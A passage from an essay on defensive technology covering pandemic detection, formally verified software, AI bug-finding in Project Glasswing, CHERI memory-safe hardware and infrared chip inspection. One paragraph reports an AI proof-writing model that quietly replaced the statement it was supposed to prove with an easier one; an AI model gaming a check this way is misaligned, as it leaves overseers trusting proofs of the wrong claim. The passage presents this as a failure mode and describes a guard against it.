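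His argument is strongest against medicines that exist before the attack. Scientists who develop a vaccine afterwards can study the actual pathogen, and the attacker can no longer change it. They may still fail if the attacker chose a pathogen that is hard to vaccinate against, and even if they succeed, the disease can spread at the doubling times above while they work.

The structural biologist Jason Kaelber gave a more optimistic assessment in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (2026), published the day before Esvelt's essay. He agrees that AI tools already let moderately skilled people alter viruses to evade existing drugs, but says that the tools cannot invent a virus from nothing and that attackers still need materials from the biology supply chain. He concludes that the most important defense is the ability to counter pandemics of viruses we already know. If he is right, CEPI's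 prototype vaccines would often give scientists a useful head start, even against an altered virus.

Kaelber also expects AI biology tools to produce cures before they cause harm. He writes that in 2022 perhaps one in a thousand designs for a protein that binds to a chosen target worked, while by 2025 the best tools succeeded about half the time. Small teams can now make progress that used to require far more people. But attackers can use the same tools, and defenders still have to run trials and manufacture billions of doses. Scharfman and Strahle (2026) similarly argue in *Biosecurity Strategy* that AI speeds up offense more than defense, because defense depends on physical infrastructure.

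Google DeepMind's *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026) describes several defensive projects. Its AlphaEvolve agent improves the algorithms that process metagenomic data, which should make surveillance cheaper. Isomorphic Labs, Google DeepMind's sister company, has set up a unit to use its drug design system during an outbreak. The paper gives no estimate of how many days this would save. Faster design alone would save little time, because Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine in two days.

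Broad-spectrum medicines partly avoid Esvelt's objection because they either target features that many viruses share or strengthen the body's general defenses. They also don't have to be designed after the attack. Their record is modest so far. The antiviral remdesivir, developed for other viruses, entered large Covid trials within weeks of the first cases outside China. In one trial it shortened recovery in hospital from 15 days to 10, but a larger World Health Organization trial found little effect on deaths.

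The most convincing reply is that detection can trigger physical protection. After an alarm, essential workers can put on stored respirators, and buildings can run their air cleaners at full power despite the noise. Unlike vaccines, these measures do not depend on a virus's particular proteins.

### Between hardening and recovery

A sequencing network is a tool for detection and response, and does not make anyone harder to infect. Its value depends on what people can do once it detects an outbreak. If respirators are already in storage, a week's warning could keep power plants and hospitals running. Officials who have no stockpile would have to rely mainly on lockdowns until a vaccine arrived.

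Vaccines can harden a population in advance only against pathogens that scientists expect. Against a new pathogen, a rapid vaccine protects people who are still uninfected when it arrives. After ten doublings from 1,000 cases, almost everyone is still uninfected, and vaccination can stop the pandemic before it does most of its damage. After 33 doublings, the uninfected are mainly people in isolated places, and the vaccine becomes a tool for recovery. It could not save a society that had already collapsed, but it would help survivors travel and rebuild safely.

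## Formally verified software and AI bug-finding

Attackers who break in through software usually exploit a flaw, where the program does something its makers did not intend. Defenders can find and fix flaws one at a time. They can also prove mathematically that certain kinds of flaw are absent, which comes closer to shutting attackers out because it does not depend on anyone having thought of the attack. Proofs used to take so much work that very few programs had them. AI has made them much easier to produce, but it has also made flaws much easier for both attackers and defenders to find.

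### How a proof covers every input

Formal verification is a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification. Suppose a program should return the larger of two whole numbers, a and b. Verifying it takes four things:

1. A specification, which states what the program must do. The result must be at least as large as both inputs, and it must equal one of them.
2. The program itself. If a is greater than b, it returns a; otherwise it returns b.
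3. A proof. If a is greater than b, the program returns a, which is at least as large as both inputs and equal to one of them. If a is not greater than b, then b is at least as large as a, and the program returns b, which also meets the specification.
4. A checker, a separate program that confirms that each step of the proof follows from the rules of logic. Widely used ones include Lean, Isabelle and Rocq (formerly Coq).

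The two cases in the proof cover every possible pair of numbers, whereas each test covers only one. If each number has 64 binary digits, there are about 3.4 × 10^38 pairs, and a computer testing a billion of them every second would need about 10^22 years to test them all.

Programs often repeat a step many times, and proofs handle this by induction. *A shallow dive into formal verification* (Buterin, 2026) uses the example of the Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, ...), where each number is the sum of the previous two. The first three are odd, odd and even. Whenever a block of three has that pattern, the next three must too, so every third number is even.

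Flaws that tests miss often occur at extreme values. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) describes a program whose arithmetic wraps around at a prime number p, as a clock does at twelve. The program looks correct for small test values and goes wrong only near p. Lean rejects the proof until the programmer states that p is above 65,792, so nobody can accidentally deploy the program with too small a prime.

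### seL4 and the Little Bird helicopter

The best-known verified program is seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel controls the hardware and keeps programs apart, so anyone who takes it over controls the whole machine. In 2009 researchers at NICTA, an Australian research institute, completed a proof that seL4's C code does what its specification states. The proof took about 20 person-years, including work on tools and libraries that later projects could reuse, compared with about two for designing and writing the kernel. The proof work uncovered 144 defects in the C code, in addition to the 16 already found through testing and everyday use.

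DARPA, the US military's research agency, then paid for trials in aircraft. When its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) program began in 2012, hackers could easily have taken over Boeing's Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Engineers rebuilt the helicopter's mission computer around seL4. In 2015 a team of professional hackers got six weeks to attack it, starting with control of one part of the onboard computer. They could not break out of that part or disturb the flight.

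One team failed for six weeks, which is limited evidence about how the design would fare against an attacker with years or a powerful AI model. But the trial was a realistic test of the design. Much of the helicopter's software was unverified, and a small verified kernel kept flaws in that software from spreading.

### AI-written proofs

Researchers have tried for years to automate proof writing. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) reports that earlier AI systems proved between 12 and 48 percent of the theorems they attempted, and that a leading system from 2025 proved 32 percent. The paper's simpler method gives each lemma, or intermediate result, to Claude Code, a general coding agent, and lets it retry up to 30 times using the checker's error messages.

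The agent proved all 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris, a library for reasoning about programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory. Proving a single lemma can take an expert hours or days. The agent also proved all 217 lemmas about the safety of standard components of the programming language Rust.

However, people had already written the definitions and stated each lemma, and the published human proofs may have been in the model's training data. *RAIN* (2026) partly addresses the concern about training data. Its proof agent succeeded more than 90 percent of the time on a project that appeared after the agent's underlying model was released, and it cost much less than general coding agents. Better organization of the work is also lowering costs. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) reports savings of up to 30.9 percent over the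 strongest rival method on problems both could solve.

The closest comparison with seL4 is a proof of xv6, a small kernel that MIT uses for teaching. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found 11 bugs while verifying the kernel with the help of AI agents (*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, 2026).

| | seL4, 2009 | xv6, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Code | About 8,700 lines of C | 6,657 lines of C and assembly |
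| Proof | About 200,000 lines | About 1.6 million lines |
| Lines of proof per line of code | About 23 | About 240 |
| Human effort | About 20 person-years | 102 days, two researchers |

Even if both researchers worked all 102 days, they spent less than 0.6 person-years, about a thirty-fifth of the effort behind seL4. This comparison leaves out the cost of the AI, and the MIT team could build on methods that did not exist in 2009. But their proof also covers several processor cores running at once, power failures and the exact bytes that the machine executes. The original seL4 proof covered a single core and assumed that the compiler, which translates C into machine instructions, was correct.

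The xv6 proof is enormous, but nobody has to read it because the checker verifies it. People still have to decide what to prove. Kaashoek and Zeldovich planned the overall approach and helped design the specifications, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

### Buterin's secure core

Buterin has argued that cybersecurity favors defense in the long run. In the May 2026 essay, he calls AI bug-finding a severe but transitional problem, and he expects defenders to be better off than before once developers have adapted. Some security experts instead expect AI to turn cybersecurity into a spending contest, in which a defender has to spend more on AI than the attacker does.

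He bases this partly on a long decline in vulnerabilities, which he credits to safer programming languages, better testing and the isolation of programs from one another. But the total number of published flaws has risen. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 93,450 in 2026 by early November, more than twice as many as in all of 2024. People are writing more software and searching it harder, so his argument depends on a decline in the number of flaws that remain in a given piece of well-maintained code, which is much harder to measure.

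Buterin expects software to split into a "secure core" and less trustworthy code around it. The outer programs would run in sandboxes, restricted environments that give each program only the permissions it needs. AI might introduce many bugs into these programs, but an attacker could not use a bug in a photo editor to get at the owner's money or messages. Developers would keep the core as small as possible and use AI to prove it correct. His candidates for such cores include operating-system kernels, Ethereum, and hardware for tasks that do not require high speed.

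The plan suits formal verification, which works best when a program's purpose is much simpler than its code. One of Buterin's examples is a STARK, a cryptographic proof that someone ran a computation correctly. The software is very complicated, but its main guarantee can be specified briefly, unlike the purpose of a social network. If the proof is valid, the program produced the claimed output, unless someone has broken the underlying cryptography.

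The xv6 proof shows a small version of the design. Users can run an unverified program in a sandbox, and the theorem guarantees that it cannot corrupt the kernel or change any files except those already open to it. But Kaashoek and Zeldovich have not proved that one program cannot read another's data, so the theorem does not rule out a sandboxed program leaking secrets. The seL4 team completed a proof of confidentiality in 2013, though it did not cover leaks through timing.

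Sandboxes themselves can fail. In October 2026 the developers of Wasmtime, software that runs untrusted programs in isolation, fixed two critical flaws that could have let a malicious program escape. The Hacker News' *Two Critical Wasmtime Flaws Could Let Malicious WebAssembly Modules Escape Sandboxes* (2026) reports that both were in Cranelift, a compiler that Wasmtime uses, and that one affected only ARM64 processors. The core therefore has to include the code that enforces a sandbox as well as the kernel.

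### Failures in verified software

A proof is only as useful as its specification. Someone verifying a program that returns the larger of two numbers might forget to require that the result equal one of the inputs. A program that always returned the largest number the computer can store would then pass. Buterin gives a more serious example, in which ten versions of Ethereum's central software are provably equivalent and all contain the same fatal flaw.

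The specification can also leave out a whole type of attack. In 1979 the computer scientist Michael Rabin proposed an encryption scheme with a proof that reading a message without the key was as hard as factoring large numbers. Ron Rivest soon showed that the same property let an attacker break the scheme if they could get messages of their choice decrypted.

Formally verified software can also fail in the parts that have no proof. Libcrux is a cryptographic library that its maker, Cryspen, promotes as formally verified. In November 2025 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda reported that, given the same input, it produced different keys and signatures on different computers. The error was in an unproved function for certain ARM processors. *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026), by the security firm Symbolic Software, describes how the firm submitted four more fixes to Cryspen's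 code within two days. The firm also complains that Cryspen dealt with the original bug quietly, and that users got a security advisory only because outsiders filed one.

CompCert, a verified C compiler, is a more encouraging case. In 2011 researchers tested compilers with randomly generated programs and found that CompCert sometimes produced a number too large for its place in a PowerPC instruction. The proof did not cover such errors because CompCert's developers had assumed that the next tool in the chain would catch them. In about six years of processor time, the tests found no errors in the verified middle part of CompCert, though they found bugs in the same part of every other compiler tested.

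Proofs also depend on a description of the machine. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used the official model of the RISC-V processor and found a bug in it. *evm.asm*, an experimental project to verify Ethereum software, carries a warning not to use it for anything of value, partly because its description of the processor does not follow the official one. In the conference talk *Your guide to formal verification when machines write Lean proofs*, Hirai (2026) suggested using languages simple enough to describe in a few pages, so that anyone interested can compare the definitions with what they know.

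An AI model that writes proofs can also prove the wrong statement. One that Buterin was using once replaced the statement it was supposed to prove with an easier one. The checker doesn't guard against this, because it accepts any valid proof. Kan and colleagues use a program that rejects any attempt to drop or alter the target lemma, but someone still has to make sure that the original statement was the right one.

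Other attacks bypass the software's logic. A chip's power consumption can reveal a secret key even if the encryption program has no bugs. Researchers can prove that a system resists such leaks, but only for the kinds of measurement their model of the attacker includes.

Most ordinary fraud needs neither a leak nor a bug. At a bank in Anthropic's program, a criminal took over a customer's email account, made fake phone calls and tried to obtain a $1.5 million transfer, which an AI model helped the bank stop. The email system could have met its specification throughout, since it is supposed to give access to anyone who logs in with the right credentials. Verified software would not prevent a hospital employee from giving a password to a convincing caller, although a well-designed core could limit what that password gives access to.

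### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organizations access to its Claude Mythos Preview model so that the makers of important software could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. It had withheld the model from the public because safeguards against misuse were not yet strong enough.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the project's partners found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in the first month. Cloudflare, which handles a large share of internet traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. In June the program expanded to organizations in more than 15 countries, including energy, water and health providers (Quartz, 2026).

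By October the partners had verified at least 129,000 flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Anthropic's scans of open-source software added 5,500. More than 33,000 of all these flaws were serious. Anthropic believes the true number is much higher, because only some partners answered the survey behind the estimate.

Open-source projects have had more trouble keeping up. Much of the internet depends on them, and volunteers maintain many of them. By late May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious vulnerabilities to maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck has followed the project's public ledger since then. On November 2, Anthropic had 37,966 findings, of which the ledger marked 217 as fixed. The number of findings had grown by nearly 12,000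 since early September, and the number of fixes by 15.

Garrity considers this a staggering failure, but the numbers make it look worse than it is. The project's dashboard covers only open-source software, so it leaves out fixes that partners made to their own products (Anthropic, 2026). Mozilla's 271 alone exceed the ledger's total. The 37,966 findings also appear to include suspected flaws that nobody has checked. The ledger also seems to miss many fixes. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) gives the ledger's count as 202, at a time when the dashboard reported 421.

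Several hundred fixes would still be few compared with the number of flaws left open. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) cites Garrity's count of 4,866 flaws that maintainers had heard about but the ledger did not mark as fixed. Many reported flaws also turn out to be less important than they look. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent as serious, while the maintainers rated 51.3 percent as serious.

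Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. Of the first 34 he assessed, 19 described no vulnerability and six described minor ones. Curl is unusually well tested, so it may not be typical, but every false report takes time that someone could spend fixing real bugs. Anthropic admits that the bottleneck is how many findings people can check, and it has sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked to receive all their reports at once.

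The security expert Bruce Schneier doubts both the data and the claim that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), he objects that Anthropic asks for trust without releasing the details. If he is right about the other models, attackers may already have comparable tools, and defenders have less of a head start than Anthropic intended.

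Garrity also points out that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities he traces to Anthropic, which he takes as evidence against the company's warnings. This evidence is weak because attackers never exploit most published vulnerabilities, and a bug-finding program that got fixes out before attackers could exploit them would produce the same low figure.

### Who gains from automated bug-finding

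Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI bug-finding to help defenders, because earlier automated tools did. The best known are fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs and record which ones make it crash. Attackers can run fuzzers too, but software makers can run them on every new version before release, and one fix protects every user who installs it. By 2023 Google's free fuzzing service, OSS-Fuzz, had helped open-source projects fix more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. In October 2026 Anthropic modeled a scanning tool for maintainers on OSS-Fuzz.

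The precedent is strongest for new code. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each AI scan has a 90 percent chance of finding each one. After one scan and fixes, about ten flaws remain, and an attacker with the same model would find about nine of them. After three rounds, the expected number of remaining flaws is 0.1. Repeated scanning before release can therefore leave an attacker almost nothing to find, if each scan has the same 90 percent chance of finding the flaws that earlier scans missed.

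If five of the flaws are beyond the model's ability, however, no number of scans will reveal them. They stay in the program until someone tries a better model, and the attacker may be the first. A proof that rules out this type of flaw holds no matter how good the attacker's model is, which is the main reason to pay for proofs even when AI scans are cheap.

Old software gives defenders less of an advantage. It is already running on billions of devices, so attackers can search it for flaws as soon as they have the tools, and weak organizations are slow to install fixes. Anthropic expects many companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview soon, and warns of a dangerous period in which people find flaws quickly but patch them slowly.

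Software also gains new flaws as it changes. AI is writing new code at great speed, and The Hacker News cites research by the security company Veracode in which about 44 percent of AI coding tasks introduced a security risk. Even AI-written patches can create new flaws. Mozilla, which Buterin quotes in support of his optimism, says that defects are finite and that defenders can now find them all. This is plausible for a program that rarely changes. The argument for a defense-favoring endgame is therefore much stronger for a small, stable core than for all the software around it.

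Some of the money for bug-finding now goes toward more lasting defenses. In August 2026 Anthropic contributed $35 million in credits to a fund for open-source security. TNW (2026) reports that the fund's grants will pay for patching, automated scanning, and designs that prevent whole classes of attack.

Anthropic also tries to preserve the defenders' head start by deciding who may use its models for security work. In one test of 50 cyberattack tasks, its safeguards stopped Claude Opus 5.5 at the first prompt of every task under ordinary users' access. With the access Anthropic gives to approved professionals who test systems by attacking them, the model completed 34. Anyone can run a proof checker on a published proof without permission, but these access rules leave a private company to judge who counts as a defender. The rules may be sensible during the transition, but they create the kind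 of dependence d/acc wants to avoid.

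## CHERI and verifiable hardware

A proof protects only the program it was written for, and most software will never have one. CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions), which the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International have been developing since 2010, provides a narrower guarantee for far more code. A CHERI processor checks every use of memory and stops a program that tries to access memory it isn't permitted to use. Developers have to recompile their programs, and sometimes adapt them, but they do not have to find the memory errors first.

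### Heartbleed

In April 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, a library that encrypted traffic for a large share of the world's websites. OpenSSL let one computer check that another was still connected by sending it a short message and asking for the same message back. The request included the message's length, which OpenSSL did not verify. An attacker could send one byte, claim it was 64 kilobytes long, and receive the byte followed by whatever lay next to it in the server's memory. That could include passwords or the private key that proved the website's identity.

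Heartbleed is a spatial memory error, in which a program reads or writes past the end of a buffer, a block of memory set aside for some data. In a temporal memory error, a program keeps using a block of memory after releasing it, when the block may already hold other data. Most operating systems, browsers and databases are written in the programming languages C and C++, which leave it to the programmer to avoid both kinds of error. Microsoft and Google have each traced about 70 percent of their security flaws to such errors.

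### From pointers to hardware capabilities

A program finds its data through pointers. On an ordinary processor a pointer is just a number that gives a place in memory, so a program that adds 60,000 to a pointer gets another pointer that works equally well. CHERI replaces pointers with hardware capabilities, which carry unforgeable limits on the memory they may reach. (The term has nothing to do with what an AI model can do.) On a 64-bit processor, a capability takes up 128 bits and one hidden extra bit. It contains:

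- an address, as before
- bounds, the lowest and highest addresses it may reach
- permissions, such as reading, writing or running code
- a validity tag, the hidden bit, which ordinary software cannot switch on.

RISC-V International (2024), which maintains an open standard for processors, sets out the rules in a draft specification. Software can make a new capability only from a valid one, and the new one cannot have wider bounds or more permissions than the original. If a program overwrites part of a capability with ordinary data, the processor clears the tag and the capability stops working. At startup the computer has a few capabilities that cover all of memory, and software derives every other capability from those.

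Suppose a program asks the memory allocator for 16 bytes and receives the block that starts at address 1000. The allocator returns a capability with bounds from 1000 to 1015. The program can read address 1015, but if it tries to read address 1016, the processor halts it, no matter what mistake caused the attempt.

How much a CHERI capability protects depends largely on where its bounds lie. OpenSSL kept incoming messages in a buffer of roughly 17 kilobytes. With bounds around that buffer, a Heartbleed request for 64 kilobytes would have crashed the program instead of leaking its secrets. A request for 10 kilobytes would have stayed inside the buffer and could still have leaked data left over from earlier messages. To prevent that, a programmer would have had to narrow the bounds to the single message.

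### Compartments

Code can reach only the memory for which it holds a capability, so developers can divide a program into compartments and give each one only the capabilities it needs. An email program might give its image viewer one capability to read a picture and another to draw in part of the window. An attacker who takes over the viewer with a malicious picture still cannot read the mail. One compartment calls another through a sealed capability. The caller can store it or pass it on but cannot alter it, and can use it only to start the other compartment's code at an approved point.

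Operating systems already separate whole programs from each other, but passing data between separated programs is slow. In a conference talk, Chisnall, who co-founded the CHERI chipmaker SCI Semiconductor, argued that CHERI compartments are easy to audit and light enough to use within a single program. They could make the sandboxes around Buterin's secure core much smaller and more numerous. Bounds mainly protect a program from its author's mistakes, but compartments can also limit the damage from a library that someone wrote or altered maliciously.

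### How many flaws CHERI would stop

*Security Analysis of CHERI ISA* (Joly, ElSherei and Amar, 2020) reviewed all the memory-safety flaws reported to Microsoft in 2019 and concluded that CHERI, combined with other protections, would have stopped at least two thirds of them with certainty. Microsoft's *An Armful of CHERIs* (2022) puts the share at about 43 percent without protection against the reuse of freed memory, and almost 70 percent with it. Roughly 12 of those 43 percentage points come from clearing memory before a program uses it, which needs no new hardware.

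If memory errors make up 70 percent of serious flaws and CHERI stops two thirds of those, it stops a little under half of all serious flaws. Few other single measures could do as much, but attackers could still exploit the rest.

The estimate for operating-system kernels is lower. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Security Impact of CHERI on the Operating System Kernel*, classified 439 published flaws in the Linux and FreeBSD kernels, with at least two people examining each. CHERI would block 61 percent if the kernel also protected freed memory, and 35 percent if it did not. The 35 percent figure applied in 2025, because the CHERI version of FreeBSD lacked that protection in its kernel. However, the flaws CHERI blocks include the most severe ones, which let an attacker read or write memory at will.

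All these estimates concern old flaws, whose discoverers had no reason to plan around CHERI. Attackers who know about it do better. Joly and colleagues wrote working exploits for several security issues in an operating system and a browser engine adapted to CHERI. *CHERI* (Watson, Chisnall and colleagues, 2024) reports that a crowd-sourced test sponsored by DARPA found two vulnerabilities in the trusted software that the protection relies on.

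The evidence for the architecture itself is stronger. Watson and colleagues, who include its main designers, describe machine-checked proofs that the instruction set specification of one CHERI processor handles bounds correctly and keeps compartments isolated, whatever code runs inside them. Ferris and Povey (2025) report in *Project Sunburst* that an Oxford team applied formal verification to the circuit design of a small CHERI core, but neither effort covers manufactured chips.

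### Morello and the cost of switching

The processor in the first set of proofs was Morello, a prototype that Arm built with Cambridge and SRI as part of a British government program called Digital Security by Design. Arm delivered it in 2021, according to *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026). Morello added CHERI to a core that cloud companies already used in their servers. The additions took up less than 6 percent of the area of the cores and caches, and the chip ran at 2.5 gigahertz. More than 40 companies tried CHERI's versions of C and C++, and several found previously unknown vulnerabilities in their own software when the processor halted it.

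Watson and colleagues report that adapting six million lines of desktop software for CHERI took one person three months and required changes to 0.026 percent of the lines, or about 1,600. The FreeBSD kernel, which handles memory more directly, needed changes to 1.4 percent of its lines. By 2024, roughly 10,000 software packages were available for CHERI, compared with 24,000 for ordinary Arm processors. Some of the CHERI packages had passed extensive tests, but others were only known to compile.

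Estimates of the loss of speed vary widely. The best result that Watson and colleagues give is a slowdown of 5.7 percent on part of a standard benchmark, using circuits re-tuned after Morello had gone into production. They expect 2 or 3 percent from a mature design. Meignan--Masson, Fink and colleagues (2026), in *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?*, tested six databases on the original Morello chip, and on an ordinary server with memory tagging, a cheaper protection:

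| Database | Lines added for CHERI | Slowdown with CHERI | Slowdown with memory tagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redis | 140 | 5% | 1% |
| LevelDB | 12 | 53% | 7% |
| SQLite | 35 | Not measurable | Not measurable |
| LadyBugDB | 55 | Negligible | 9 to 14% |
| DuckDB | Only simple queries worked | Not tested | Up to 5% |
| MySQL | Could not be adapted | Not tested | Up to 6% |

LevelDB does badly because it keeps recent data in a structure made largely of pointers. CHERI doubles the size of each pointer, so fewer fit in the processor's fast cache. Memory use also rose by as much as 66 percent in Redis and LevelDB. SQLite and LadyBugDB needed hardly any more memory because they mostly find their data through plain integers.

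MySQL failed for a different reason. It depends on OpenSSL, the library that contained Heartbleed, and the researchers found no CHERI version of OpenSSL they could use. A project may need to change very few lines of its own code and still have to wait for someone else to adapt a library.

### What CHERI leaves open

Bounds alone don't protect freed memory. After a program frees a block, its old capability still works, even once the block holds another user's data. *Cornucopia* describes a remedy called revocation. The system quarantines freed blocks and sweeps through memory to invalidate every capability that still points to them before letting programs reuse the blocks. This protection is certain, not probabilistic, but sweeping takes time and quarantined memory sits idle. Revocation also doesn't cover the stack, because the short-lived variables stored there come and go too quickly. Kernels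 free memory so quickly that Li and colleagues are not sure a practical scheme exists for them.

Other attacks involve no memory error. A hospital program that checks the wrong account number can show one patient's records to another while using its memory correctly. Attackers can also get past both CHERI and verified software with stolen passwords or side channels, such as a chip's power consumption.

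CHERI also turns many break-ins into crashes. That is a great improvement against an attacker who wants to steal data or take control, but not against one who wants to shut down a water plant, since that attacker can resend the same request after every restart. Compartments help because a well-designed system can restart the one that failed and keep the rest running.

### Rust and memory tagging

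Developers can also avoid memory errors by using a language that doesn't allow them. Rust is the main alternative to C for low-level software. Its compiler rejects programs that might use a block of memory after freeing it, and it adds checks that stop a program from going past the end of a buffer. Li and colleagues estimate that Rust would prevent 84 percent of a set of flaws in Linux device drivers, compared with 70 percent for CHERI with revocation and 38 percent for CHERI without it.

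Rust works on ordinary processors, but developers have to rewrite old code in it. Watson and colleagues estimate that there are more than 12 billion lines of open-source C and C++. Rust programs also contain sections marked "unsafe", where the compiler relaxes its rules for low-level tasks, and one mistake there can expose all of a program's memory. CHERI complements Rust because it would still enforce its bounds in those sections.

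Rust and similar languages have the best record in actual use. Meignan--Masson and colleagues cite figures from Android, where memory errors fell from 76 percent of vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 percent in 2024. Google achieved this largely by writing new code in memory-safe languages and leaving most of the old code in place. CHERI has no comparable record, because hardly anyone uses it yet.

Memory tagging needs the fewest changes to software. Arm's version marks each 16-byte piece of memory with one of 16 tags and puts a matching tag in the pointer. If the two differ, the processor reports an error. When a program frees a block, the allocator changes the block's tag, so old pointers usually stop working. But with only 16 tags, two blocks sometimes get the same tag by chance. In tests of 200 runs each, Meignan--Masson and colleagues found that tagging caught 89 percent of out-of-bounds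 accesses and 88 percent of uses of freed memory. CHERI caught every out-of-bounds access.

At that rate, an attacker who tries one out-of-bounds access on each of 1,000 servers gets past the check on about 110 of them. If the attack requires two such accesses, each with an independent chance of matching the tag, it gets through on about 12. Failed attempts crash programs, which may alert the defenders. Tagging therefore makes attacks less reliable and easier to notice, but a patient attacker with many targets can still succeed.

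Apple introduced a stricter version, Memory Integrity Enforcement, with the iPhone 17 in September 2025. It is always on for the phone's kernel and more than 70 other system processes. Apple's allocators give neighboring blocks different tags, so an access that runs past the end of one block into the next always fails. An access that lands farther away can still succeed if the tags happen to match. Apple also tries to keep attackers from learning the tags through side channels, which would let them avoid guessing.

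| | Out-of-bounds access | Use of freed memory | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHERI | Certain | Certain with revocation, except on the stack | New processors and recompiled software |
| Rust | Certain outside "unsafe" code | Certain outside "unsafe" code | Rewriting old programs |
| Arm's memory tagging | Probabilistic | Probabilistic | Slower writes to memory |
| Apple's version | Certain for the neighboring block, otherwise probabilistic | Probabilistic | Works only on recent Apple chips |

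### CHERI chips in 2025 and 2026

The first commercial CHERI chips are microcontrollers, the small processors inside sensors, locks and industrial equipment. They use CHERIoT, a compact version of CHERI that Microsoft designed. A microcontroller has so little memory that sweeping it for old capabilities is quick, which makes revocation much easier than on a server.

In 2024, Watson and colleagues expected SCI Semiconductor to start shipping such chips at the end of that year. CHERIoT Platform's *CHERIoT 1.0* (November 2025) reported that the first ones were still on their way back from the factory and that mass production was planned for 2026. CHERIoT Platform's *ICENI on a development board* (March 2026) announced their arrival. The ICENI chip runs at up to 250 megahertz, a tenth of Morello's clock speed, and protects freed memory deterministically.

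By September SCI had £7.7 million in government contracts and more than £2 million in orders, and had raised another £5 million from investors, according to Today's Startup News' *SCI Semiconductor Raises £5M* (2026). Its chief executive linked the demand to AI systems that find hundreds of critical vulnerabilities. The company also links memory errors to about 70 percent of cyberattacks, which is doubtful because the well-known figure is a share of the flaws at large software companies, and many attacks start with a stolen password.

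Codasip, a European processor designer, sold its low-end business to the chipmaker Onsemi and now works only on processors with CHERI, according to Jon Peddie Research's *Onsemi picks up Codasip's low-end RISC-V business for $14.5 million* (2026). Codasip sees demand mainly in defense and critical infrastructure.

Larger processors are further behind. Meignan--Masson and colleagues describe CHERI as available only on research hardware, which is still true of servers. Chipmakers have little reason to add it before their customers' software can use it. A common standard would help, but RISC-V International was still working on one in November 2025, three months after the final approval date in its *CHERI Ratification Plan*.

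### Checking that a chip matches its design

CHERI protects a computer only if its chip matches the design. A factory could add a hidden circuit that sets validity tags on request, or someone in the supply chain could swap the chip. Either could give an attacker access to all of memory, and ordinary software tests would probably not reveal it. Buyers cannot easily check the circuits inside a sealed chip the way they can check a downloaded program's digital signature.

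In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin calls for much higher standards of hardware security and suggests the IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) project as a starting point. Andrew "bunnie" Huang, the open-hardware designer who created IRIS, wants to give ordinary people real reasons to trust their devices. NLnet (2024), a foundation that supports open technology, compares IRIS to checking a signature on software.

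The method works because silicon is transparent to infrared light. The user shines an infrared lamp on the back of a chip and photographs it with an infrared-sensitive sensor, like those in surveillance cameras. Metal wiring covers the front of the chip, but the camera can see the transistor layer clearly from the back. The chip stays on its circuit board. Other methods often require removing or destroying the chip, so they can show that a sample was genuine but not that the user's own chip is.

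Huang explains on his blog, bunnie studios, how infrared imaging could expose hidden memory. A malicious chip might contain extra memory in which to store stolen keys or prepare an attack, and software could search possible addresses practically forever without finding it. But even the smallest memory blocks are much larger than the finest detail in an infrared image, so someone with a simple home setup could count them and compare the result with the published design of the Baochip-1x chip.

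IRIS has serious limits. According to Huang's slides for a congress of the hacker association CCC, it does not work on chips in plastic packages, which are very common. It also needs lightly doped silicon, which has few added impurities, because the heavily doped kind that Intel uses scatters too much light. Manufacturers therefore have to plan for inspection when they design and package a chip. An infrared camera also cannot show details much smaller than half a micrometer. An area that wide holds dozens of transistors on a chip as advanced as Morello, so a saboteur who altered only a few could escape notice.

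An image of a chip also proves little without a trusted design to compare it with, and most companies keep their designs secret. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) sets out a research agenda for secure chips whose users would not have to trust the manufacturer. The approach would combine open designs, imaging, circuits that resist physical attacks, and secret keys derived from tiny physical differences between chips.

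The makers of many existing secure chips put resistance to tampering ahead of inspection, because they want to keep everyone, including the device's owner, away from the keys inside. Huang's earlier device, Precursor, avoids this problem by using a programmable chip whose circuits the user can configure. In bunnie studios' *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates*, he writes that such chips make Precursor expensive, and that a dedicated chip would be a much cheaper alternative if people had a reason to trust it. IRIS could provide part of that reason for a small device that stores passwords or keys. Buterin expects critical hardware to need more than photographs of finished chips, and wants manufacturers to build verification into production from the start. He adds that the same tools could help countries check each other's compliance with a treaty on AI hardware.

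## Whether people can be hardened against AI persuasion

Persuasion can get around verified software and trustworthy chips, and it could undermine other defenses too if it convinced enough people not to build them. But it is hard to define what a barrier against persuasion should block. Air filters and CHERI processors apply a fixed rule, whereas misleading and informative arguments reach people through the same channel. A barrier that blocked every argument would prevent people from being taught as well as manipulated.

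### Why belief has no specification

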